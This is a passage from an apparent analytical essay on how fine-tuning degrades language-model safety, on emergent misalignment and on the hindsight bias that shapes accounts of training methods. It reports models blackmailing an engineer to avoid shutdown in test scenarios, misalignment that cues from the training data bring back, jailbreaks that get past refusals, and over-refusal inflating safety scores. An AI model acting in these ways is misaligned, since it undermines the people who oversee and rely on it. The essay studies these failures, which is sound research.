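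Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, suspected that poor settings were to blame for the loss of safety after fine-tuning. They started from the settings of Qi and colleagues, including a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of small batches combined into each update. They gave each model 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot". After Llama 2 7B Chat was fine-tuned on Dolly with the default settings, 16.0% of its answers were unsafe. The best settings reduced this to 4.6% without any safety data or special safety method, and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89.

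Their explanation is that a model's refusals are more sensitive to changes in its weights than its general abilities are. When they added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights, the refusals disappeared while the quality of ordinary answers declined only slowly. The model also gave more unsafe answers the farther fine-tuning moved its weights. A developer who checks only ordinary performance could therefore choose a learning rate that is too high for safety without noticing.

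Tuning helped less on other tests. The table shows results for three models trained on Dolly, first with the default settings and then with the best settings. The jailbreak prompts disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain harmful requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts | Score on harmless prompts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5 → 74.8 |
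| Qwen 3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi 3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9 → 77.6 |

All three models became safer, but nearly half of the jailbreak prompts still worked on the tuned Llama model. All three also did worse on harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the models refusing more prompts of every kind. For Llama trained on Alpaca, tuning cut unsafe answers from 18.5% to 8.1% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.98 to 4.67. Kim and colleagues showed that settings matter a lot, but they didn't show that careful tuning removes the problem.

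### The same training with another seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much results like these vary by chance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on Alpaca with LoRA, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They tested every model on 440 unsafe instructions after each of five epochs. In the most extreme case, two Llama models that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the instructions.

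That 9-point range is not much smaller than the 11-point improvement that tuning brought to Llama 2 on Dolly. The two aren't directly comparable, because a rate close to zero has less room to vary than one near 80%. But Kim and colleagues report only one score per set-up in their main results, so it's hard to say how much of the 11-point improvement would recur with different seeds.

The direction of the effect was much more stable. All four combinations of model and dataset became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning, whatever the seed. However, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, while its footnotes link to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and the results are weaker evidence of how fine-tuning affects a finished chat model.

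A further experiment suggests that the content of the data matters more than training itself. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written. Llama was far less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the originals, and one epoch on the Dolly questions with its own answers even made it slightly safer than before training. Fine-tuning also made GPT-4o-mini less harmful, probably because OpenAI applies its own safeguards to customers' fine-tuned models.

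### A collapse after 100 examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reported a much larger loss of safety. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6% to 75%. In two versions with extra safety training, the share rose from zero to 60% and 86%. They traced the change to the model's final layers, where signals that favour complying outweighed signals that favour refusing. They cite Kim and colleagues for the rival explanation that the training settings were too aggressive, but they did not test it with a sweep. All their full fine-tuning runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 2.5 times the default that Kim and colleagues had found too harsh.

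Their own results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, suggest that this rate was much too high.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Harmful requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

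MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left the model scoring barely above that, and no developer would release such a model. These runs show what happens to safety when fine-tuning badly damages a model overall, not when it goes well.

The result for LoRA with 5,000 examples is harder to dismiss, because the model lost only three points on MMLU yet answered almost half of the harmful requests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also reports that fine-tuning often compromises safety, even with LoRA. But the damage varied between models. With the same LoRA training, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

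### Where the studies really disagree

Most of these findings are compatible. Fraser and colleagues used a single learning rate, so they could not tell whether a different one would have protected their models. The full fine-tuning results of Guo and colleagues fit the view that harsh settings destroy refusals. The word "inevitably" looks wrong, but the weaker claim that harmless fine-tuning often reduces safety has held up in every team's results.

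The two studies conflict on LoRA. Kim and colleagues found 3.7% unsafe answers after LoRA training on Dolly, which has about 15,000 examples, while Guo and colleagues found 44.8% after training on 5,000 examples from Alpaca. The teams used different models, harmful requests and methods of grading the answers. They may also have used very different learning rates. Guo and colleagues trained LoRA at 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Kim and colleagues give 2 × 10⁻⁵ as their standard rate. Lee and colleagues found in their sweeps that LoRA often learns very little at rates that low. If Kim and colleagues used their standard rate for LoRA, their model may have stayed safe because it hardly changed.

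A sweep of LoRA's learning rate on one model could settle this, if the team reported both how often the model gave unsafe answers and how well it learned the new task at each setting. If unsafe answers increased whenever the model learned the task properly, the trade-off would be real. If the model learned the task equally well at some settings and kept its refusals intact, the losses that other teams reported would mostly reflect poor tuning.

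### Emergent misalignment, and a repair that looked too easy

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on subjects the training didn't cover, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to programming. Later teams produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

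Several researchers then reported that a small amount of good data could reverse the misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how durable this repair was. They prepared 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and trained Qwen2.5 14B Instruct first on the risky answers, then on the safe ones, then on the risky ones again. During training they regularly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled answers.

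The risky answers quickly produced emergent misalignment, and about 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of it. The repair also seemed to protect the model, which stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. Then the team noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they reran the experiment with each safe answer adjusted to be about as long as its risky counterpart, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model.

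Rao and colleagues conclude that the rapid repair was largely due to answer length. Their evidence is clearer for the lost protection than for the speed of the repair, since they still describe a trend towards realignment with the matched answers. They also don't establish why length mattered. The model may have learned to associate risky advice with short answers, in which case training it to write longer ones would have avoided the bad behaviour without removing it.

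The eight questions are another weak point, because small changes to them can have large effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested four misaligned models on the same questions with a few random tokens added to the end of each, in 200 variations. The tokens left the questions' meaning largely unchanged, but a question's average score, on a 100-point scale of how harmful the answers were, typically varied by 52 to 74 points depending on which tokens were added.

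### Repairs that pass the usual test

Some repairs work on the standard questions and fail on others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common ones:

- diluting the bad data with harmless data
- fine-tuning the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model will connect the behaviour with that instruction.

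Each repair could make a model look aligned in standard tests. But when a prompt contained cues from the original bad data, the model showed the same broad misalignment as one that had received no repair. For example, a model trained on insecure code could behave well until a question looked like a programming task. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports a related problem in seven experimental set-ups. Researchers could misread their results if they didn't control how far the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

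The length of training matters too. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a defence that penalizes changes in selected internal features while the model trains on bad data. The defence held up for one epoch, the standard length in those experiments, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. The longer runs used a constant learning rate of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ instead of one that fell steadily from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. The average rate over the first epoch was therefore the same, so more aggressive training in that epoch is unlikely to explain the failure.

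Guo and colleagues also report a quick repair for the damage that harmless fine-tuning causes. After the 100-example runs, training on just ten examples of safe behaviour reduced the share of harmful requests answered to zero. The repaired models still did well on tests such as MMLU, but those tests would not show whether a model had also started to refuse harmless requests, and a model can easily reach zero by refusing too much.

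### Which findings about emergent misalignment held up?

Changing how the learning rate rises and falls during training made little difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, including smooth decay, decay with restarts and repeated cycles. They wanted to know whether any schedule would let the model learn the advice without becoming broadly misaligned, so they looked for the largest advantage of this kind between any two runs:

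$$D=\max_{A,B\,:\,L_A<L_B}\big(S_A-S_B\big)$$

Here S is a run's alignment score and L is its training loss. D is large if some run A learned the training data better than run B and still behaved much better on other subjects.

D shrank as the team used more test questions, and with large samples no schedule had a meaningful advantage. A team using only a few questions could therefore have picked a schedule that looked safer by luck. In most of the experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, so a schedule that seems to prevent emergent misalignment may just make the model learn less. The schedule experiments covered one model and one dataset, and all the training used LoRA.

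These results are consistent with the finding that settings matter for harmless data. A model can in principle learn to follow everyday instructions without losing its refusals, and good settings may help it do so. Risky financial advice is itself harmful, so there may be no settings under which a model learns to give it and stays safe.

The format of the data had a much larger effect than the schedule. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Across their models and datasets, changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. They found that data written as advice generally did more damage, because it resembles the test questions more closely. Two teams could therefore train on the same bad content in different formats and disagree about how dangerous it is.

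Before any bad training, they also measured how far the model's internal representation of each test prompt was from its representation of the training data. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after training, and this pattern was fairly consistent across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. That figure is somewhat inflated because they reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, but the pattern also appeared in many other layers.

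Repairs that act on a model's internal state transferred less well. Researchers can extract a "misalignment direction" from a misaligned model and remove it, which is similar to steering with sparse autoencoders. When Li and colleagues did this to a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed a direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's rate rose to 15.3%.

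The training method can also matter. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found a direction that can cause emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 32B. Whether training uses that direction depends on the method, so a safeguard developed with LoRA may not work for full fine-tuning.

Comparing different kinds of misalignment is even harder because researchers often use different settings to produce each one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ to teach smaller models to flatter users or exploit flawed rewards, but 10⁻⁵ for emergent misalignment. It ran experiments with five random seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one for the 70-billion-parameter models because of the cost.

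### Training on cases like the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes acted in seriously harmful ways in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its own models. The company tested them on three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

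They first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI resisted the temptation, but the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. To improve the answers, they told the model that wrote them to think about ethics and transparency, then removed those instructions before training. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

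Training on these cases did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of behaviour. A team that looked only at the honeypots would have missed this and called the training a success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them.

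In a different dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. About 3 million tokens of this "difficult advice" reduced misalignment in the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

The new dataset's success depended on having Claude rewrite each of its draft answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. If the team had skipped that step, they could reasonably have concluded that advice about dilemmas doesn't help.

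Choosing a data mixture by its score on a safety test creates the same selection problem as choosing a seed or a learning rate that way. Suppose a mixture's score, measured relative to the average candidate, is s = g + e. Here g is the improvement that carries over to other situations, and e is the part that is specific to the test. If g and e are independent and normally distributed across the candidates, the expected general improvement from a mixture with score s is:

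$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\;s$$

If the standard deviation of the test-specific part (e) is twice that of the general part (g), only a fifth of the winner's lead will carry over to other settings. Data that closely resemble the test make this worse, because they can raise e a great deal while hardly changing g.

Unlike an advantage from a lucky seed, this kind doesn't disappear when someone repeats the experiment. The model has learned to behave well in those scenarios and will do so under every seed, so only a test that differs from the training data can reveal the problem.

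The separate audit is therefore the most valuable part of the evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it has limits. Anthropic designed the training, the honeypots and the audit, and the comparison used an older version of the audit. If the company kept choosing datasets by their audit scores, its training would gradually overfit to the audit as well. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that audits such as Petri, the company's automated auditing tool, are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

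Similar doubts apply to safeguards for models whose weights anyone can download. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* found that evaluations can easily make these safeguards look more durable than they are.

### Why safety is harder to tune for than accuracy

Serious failures are often rare, so measuring them takes a lot of testing. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new setting has halved the rate of unsafe answers, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The team needs about 250 prompts per model if the rate falls from 16% to 8%, but about 47,000 if it falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. A sweep needs that many prompts for each setting.

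A perfect score can also be misleading. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a tuned model gave no unsafe answers to the 520 harmful requests. Its true rate of unsafe answers to requests of that kind could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170, at the 95% confidence level.

Averages can hide the failures that matter most. When Fraser and colleagues asked their Dolly-trained Mistral model for hate speech, the average toxicity of its answers was fairly low, but some answers were extremely toxic. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that fine-tuning should limit how often a model becomes less safe, and proposes a training method that caps that rate instead of adding an average safety penalty to the loss.

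The judges are unreliable as well. Kim and colleagues count an answer as safe if it contains any phrase on a list that includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", even if the answer is harmful. One answer they print as an example of good behaviour tells the user not to spread fake news, but it would count as unsafe because it contains none of the listed phrases.

GPT-4o also rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). For Llama 2 on Dolly, tuning reduced the average rating from 1.59 to 1.34. Measured from the safest score of 1, that is a 43% reduction, compared with 71% by keyword matching. The two measures aren't equivalent, because the ratings also reflect how harmful each answer was, but they would give a reader rather different impressions.

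Language models can be inaccurate judges too. Li and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between their judge's scores and human scores for 200 answers. The correlation with two other language models was also about 0.6. They considered the judge reliable enough, which is reasonable for averages over hundreds of prompts, as long as its errors don't favour one method.

Even a small rate of false alarms becomes a serious problem when real failures are rare. If p is the true share of unsafe answers, m the share of these that the judge misses and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is:

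$$q=p(1-m)+(1-p)f$$

If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the judge misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the measured unsafe rate is 2.9% and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are safe. Halving the true rate would only lower the measured rate to 2.4%. Someone who tunes a model against this judge could make more apparent progress by avoiding phrases that trigger false alarms than by making the model safer.

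Researchers also disagree about what to measure. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on most of these tests but be useless, so any safety score needs a matching test of helpfulness, and someone has to decide how to weigh the two. Anthropic had trouble with this in its own training. When Kutasov and colleagues selected examples using the preference model from their RLHF training, they got worse results than when they used a language model that only checked whether the AI had resisted the temptation. They think the preference model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such dilemmas.

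Different tests can also measure different kinds of failure. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment, because emergent misalignment mainly affects how a model answers harmless questions. A team that tuned its training using only harmful requests as a test could have missed the problem.

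## How do accounts of success change once the outcome is known?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it had looked beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This matters for judging post-training methods because a later sweep can show which settings work, but not what researchers expected when they first tried a method. To learn about those expectations, readers depend heavily on papers, textbooks and talks by people who already knew the result.

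Other errors can also distort an account of a method that does badly in spring at a high learning rate and well in autumn at a low one. A researcher who remembers expecting the success may be showing hindsight bias. A team that tried six learning rates, and then writes that it had predicted the best one, is presenting a guess made after the results as one made before. A survey that mentions only the steps leading to the success treats the past as steady progress towards the present. Someone who credits the method's success to its elegance, but blames a rival's failure on bad luck, is applying different standards to the two methods.

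### What people think they would have known

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff gave students a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the description. The others also read a sentence stating that one of the four outcomes had occurred, which was false for most of them.

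Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% among students who did not know the outcome and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who were not, by 10.8 points on average.

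The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to the description, British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who didn't know the result rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.8 among those who thought the British had won and 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Low learning rates may have become prominent in accounts of DPO in a similar way, since the original paper's appendix had included a suitable rate from the start.

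Some of this could be learning rather than bias, because the result of a war is evidence about the two armies. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. When students guessed how others who hadn't been told the outcome had answered, knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. These errors are harder to defend as learning, because both tasks asked for judgments made without knowing the outcome.

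Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully replicated the finding with 890 people, reporting a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. Their 95% interval, 0.07 to 0.37, excludes zero but isn't centred on 0.12, so one of these figures may be a misprint. The other failed replication, from 2024, also measured symptoms of depression, and its result is described in nearly the same words, so the two may be one experiment. Hundreds of other papers have studied hindsight bias, so one or two failures aren't enough reason to dismiss it. But its size clearly varies, and these experiments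 didn't test researchers remembering their own projects.

### Hypotheses that come after the results

HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them (Kerr, 1998, *HARKing*). Unlike hindsight bias, which is an error of judgement, HARKing is a way of writing a paper, so someone with a perfect memory can still do it.

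Rubin's *When Does HARKing Hurt?* also treats leaving out hypotheses that the results did not support as a form of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). This form is probably the most relevant to tuning. A team that tries six useless changes has six chances of a lucky result. If one change appears to work, and the paper presents it as the team's original idea and omits the other five, readers have no reason to allow for the extra chances.

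The overall harm of HARKing is less clear. Kerr conceded that its harms might not exceed its benefits, and *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) argued that the twelve harms Kerr proposed were misconceived or lacked evidence. This defence has some force in machine learning, because other teams can often run a method themselves, and the result won't depend on when its inventors thought of their explanation. But that helps only if another team does run it, and it doesn't reveal the failures that the first team left out.

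### Histories of the winners

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticized historians who divided the people of the past into friends and enemies of progress and told a story that led up to the present. Fischhoff quotes a similar complaint from the historian R. H. Tawney, that historians create "an appearance of inevitability" by emphasizing the forces that won and playing down those that lost.

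A history like this can be misleading because of what the historian selects, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, an account of preference training that runs from PPO to DPO to Zephyr leaves out less successful rivals such as RRHF and PRO. Using present knowledge to study the past isn't a fault in itself, though. The 2026 sweep by Mahadik and colleagues helps explain what could have gone wrong with DPO in 2023, even though nobody had those results then.

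David Bloor argued in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Until then, many had explained true beliefs by the evidence and false ones by prejudice or social pressure. Philosophers have objected that Bloor's approach plays down the most obvious reason for believing something true, which is that the evidence supports it.

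A version of the rule for training methods avoids this objection. It requires asking the same questions about the winner and the loser, such as how many settings people tried, which data they used and how good the software was. "It worked better" is still a good answer, provided somebody has checked it for both methods.

### When does a failed run count against a method?

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s. The physicist Joseph Weber had reported detecting them, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either the waves were not there or the new detectors were not good enough. Physicists could judge a detector only if they knew whether it should have found waves, which was the point in dispute. Collins called this circularity the experimenters' regress.

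When a method fails in an untuned run, its critics can blame the method and its supporters can blame the settings. People often judge the settings by the score, which is what they were arguing about. Xu and colleagues' DPO model, which scored zero on CodeContests, is an example.

A little probability shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance, before the run, that the method works at some reasonable setting. Let d be the chance that the run would reveal this if it were true, and suppose that a useless method always fails. After a failure, the chance that the method works is:

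$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

Consider a method that is thought to have a 50% chance of being good before it is tested. If a single untuned run had a 20% chance of revealing a good method, its failure lowers that probability only to 44%. If a wide sweep had an 80% chance, its failure lowers the probability to 17%. Two people can therefore see the same failed run and reasonably reach different conclusions because they disagree about how likely it was to reveal a good method.

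The philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins that physicists could get around the problem by sending artificial pulses into a detector and measuring how well it picked them up. Similarly, a post-training team can run its code on a model and dataset where the method has already succeeded. If the team reproduces the known result, its code is probably sound, and a failure elsewhere becomes more informative. This doesn't show that the settings suit the new task, but a sweep whose best value lies well inside the range tested would help show that.

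### Speculation and the source of gains

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes two habits among machine learning researchers. They often present speculation as explanation, and readers believe it because it appears in a scientific paper. They also credit gains to the wrong part of their work, typically to a new architecture when better tuning was responsible. As an example of the second habit, the paper cites a study by Melis and colleagues that compared several celebrated language model designs with the LSTM, a type of network from 1997. When all the designs were tuned with equal care, the LSTM performed best.

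A team that hasn't tested which change produced its gain can choose the most interesting explanation, and readers may then copy the new design and ignore the tuning.

Lipton and Steinhardt included examples from their own papers and otherwise preferred work by established researchers, to avoid singling out students. Their examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and they label their view that it is getting worse as speculation. They also praise the paper that introduced dropout, a method of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, for keeping its comparison of dropout to sexual reproduction in a section called "Motivation", where readers would not mistake it for a finding.

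### Batch normalization and its explanation

Their main example of speculation is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced at Google. A neural network passes data through a series of layers. For each value x entering a normalized step, the method subtracts the average over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\,\hat x+\beta$$

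Here μ_B and σ_B² are the mean and variance of x over the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training also adjusts γ and β, so the output can have a different scale and mean if that works better. This β is unrelated to the one in DPO. With batch normalization, an image classifier reached its original accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy explained this with "internal covariate shift". Whenever training changes the early layers, the later layers receive different inputs and have to readjust. Normalizing the inputs should keep them steadier, so the later layers can learn faster. This reasoning may well have come before the results, so this isn't necessarily HARKing.

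Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the original batch normalization paper never specified how to measure internal covariate shift, yet a later paper described the problem as "well-known". *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) similarly objects that the idea is too vague to refute easily, and argues that the method's success can be explained without it.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalization helps training by keeping the inputs to later layers stable. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization layer, changing the noise's average and spread at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalization. If stability explained the benefit, the noisy network should have lost its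 advantage. Instead, it trained almost as well as the network with batch normalization and no noise, and much better than the network without batch normalization.

They also measured the shift in a way that relates more directly to training. Let G be the gradient for layer i at step t, meaning the direction in which training would adjust that layer's weights. Let G′ be the gradient for the same layer after the earlier layers have made their updates. The shift is the distance between them:

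$$\mathrm{ICS}_{t,i}=\lVert G_{t,i}-G'_{t,i}\rVert_2$$

By this measure, networks with batch normalization had about as much shift as networks without it, and sometimes more. A simplified 25-layer network had almost no shift without batch normalization, but adding it made the two gradients nearly uncorrelated. The networks with batch normalization still performed far better.

A defender of the original explanation could object that each noisy layer in the noise experiment feeds into another normalized layer, which can remove part of the noise. The second test doesn't have this weakness. The original explanation failed in the forms tested, although someone could still propose another definition of the shift.

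Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and proofs under certain conditions. Other kinds of normalization that made the inputs less stable worked about as well. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers a rival account, suggesting that part of the benefit comes from letting training adjust the length and direction of a set of weights separately.

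The original explanation still appears in recent texts, despite the 2018 experiments. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes later layers as "constantly chasing a moving target", and *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) also gives internal covariate shift as the reason to normalize. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) does the same in its main text but adds in a footnote that the real reason is still debated. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the two accounts complementary and says the smoothing account is easier to test. Four texts are too few to show how common each view is.

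Batch normalization did improve training, even though its inventors' explanation of why was probably wrong. A weak explanation is therefore poor evidence that a method owes its success to hyperparameter luck. Santurkar and colleagues found that batch normalization let networks train well over a wider range of learning rates, which, if anything, reduced the role of luck.

### Two versions of one textbook passage

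Google's SLiC-HF method came out shortly before DPO but never became nearly as popular. Lambert discusses both in a chapter of his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and copies of the chapter from 18 November 2025 and 1 February 2026 differ.

| Topic | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why SLiC-HF did not catch on | "a combination of luck and effectiveness" | "a combination of factors" |
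| How easy adoption is to explain | No comment | "always a tricky task" |
| Why DPO mattered | It made experiments easier to start | The same, plus lower compute and easier implementation |
| Why DPO took a few months to spread | People had to find the right data and low learning rates | Unchanged |

The copies don't show why Lambert changed the wording. The earlier version contains two testable claims, that SLiC-HF was less effective than DPO and that chance played a part. The later version is more cautious, which is reasonable if nobody has the evidence to separate the causes. But it is almost impossible to refute, since any outcome results from a combination of factors.

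By Bloor's standard, the revision made the passage less balanced. It made the reasons for DPO's success more specific and the reasons for SLiC-HF's failure vaguer. The general warning about explaining adoption could also apply to DPO, but it appears only beside SLiC-HF and not in the account of DPO's delay.

The February copy also has a new caption about the "fierce debate" that followed DPO's release, which restores some of the uncertainty that a progress history would leave out. The caption adds that many people, including some in top labs, were getting "immense benefit" from DPO. Lambert's November 2023 post had reported little sign of companies using it, but the caption gives no dates, so the two may describe different periods. Still, the older post better shows how doubtful the outcome once looked.

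### Do these stories change what people adopt?

It's tempting to conclude that stories like these help decide which methods win. They might also just describe choices that people have already made.

An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers would all see the same results for a losing method, but half would read that it had been badly tuned and half that it was inherently weak. They would then decide how to spend a fixed amount of compute. If the first group tested the method more often, the explanation would have affected their choice. An observational study could compare teams that had similar software and results but had heard different explanations, and check whether their choices later diverged. None of the studies discussed here used either design.

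The dates in DPO's history count against the strong claim. Lambert's account of low learning rates appeared after Zephyr, so it can't have caused Zephyr's success, and the Tülu 2 team copied Zephyr's settings rather than acting on a story about them. The account could still have influenced people who took up DPO later. Batch normalization remained popular after its explanation failed, so its users apparently didn't depend on it. But this is weak evidence, because the method was already standard by then and many users may never have heard of the correction.

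Psychologists have tested some of the steps by which a story might affect adoption. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff described experiments to people and found that those who saw the actual results thought them less surprising and more likely to hold up if the experiments were repeated. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports a successful replication with 608 people and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. A developer who expects a result to hold up might well skip the sweep that would check it.

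Explanations could strengthen this effect, but the evidence conflicts. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1995 study by Wong in which explanations made findings about teaching, some of which Wong had reversed, seem more obvious. In their own experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, Munnich and colleagues found little sign that results or explanations changed people's expectations. The students who read explanations were even slightly more surprised on average. However, every participant had to explain how the study could have turned out differently before giving a rating, and the team suspects that this removed the bias. If so, people could easily do the same exercise before adopting a method.

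The last step, in which hindsight affects later decisions, has the least support. According to *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (Silverstein, 2025), psychologists had long suspected that hindsight bias makes people more confident in their next decisions, but Silverstein knew of no earlier evidence that it does. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), likewise presents overconfidence about the future as a possibility in extreme cases.

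Tidy explanations can also be useful. A newcomer who reads that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates will probably avoid 3 × 10⁻⁴, which helps even if the explanation gets the history slightly wrong. Ioffe and Szegedy's theory of covariate shift led them to batch normalization, which worked. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* uses the same theory to recommend a different kind of normalization for small batches. That advice is sound whether or not covariate shift matters, because averages over small batches are unreliable.

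Lipton and Steinhardt accept part of this defence. They mention a breakthrough paper on image recognition that combined several techniques without ablations. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the experiments took so much compute that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. The advice to use a low learning rate passes that test fairly well.

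People use an explanation of why a method failed to decide whether to try it again, and "a combination of factors" doesn't help them decide. SLiC-HF, for example, might be worth a new hyperparameter sweep if it lost partly through luck, but probably not if it lost because it was less effective.

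## What besides tuning decides which methods are adopted?

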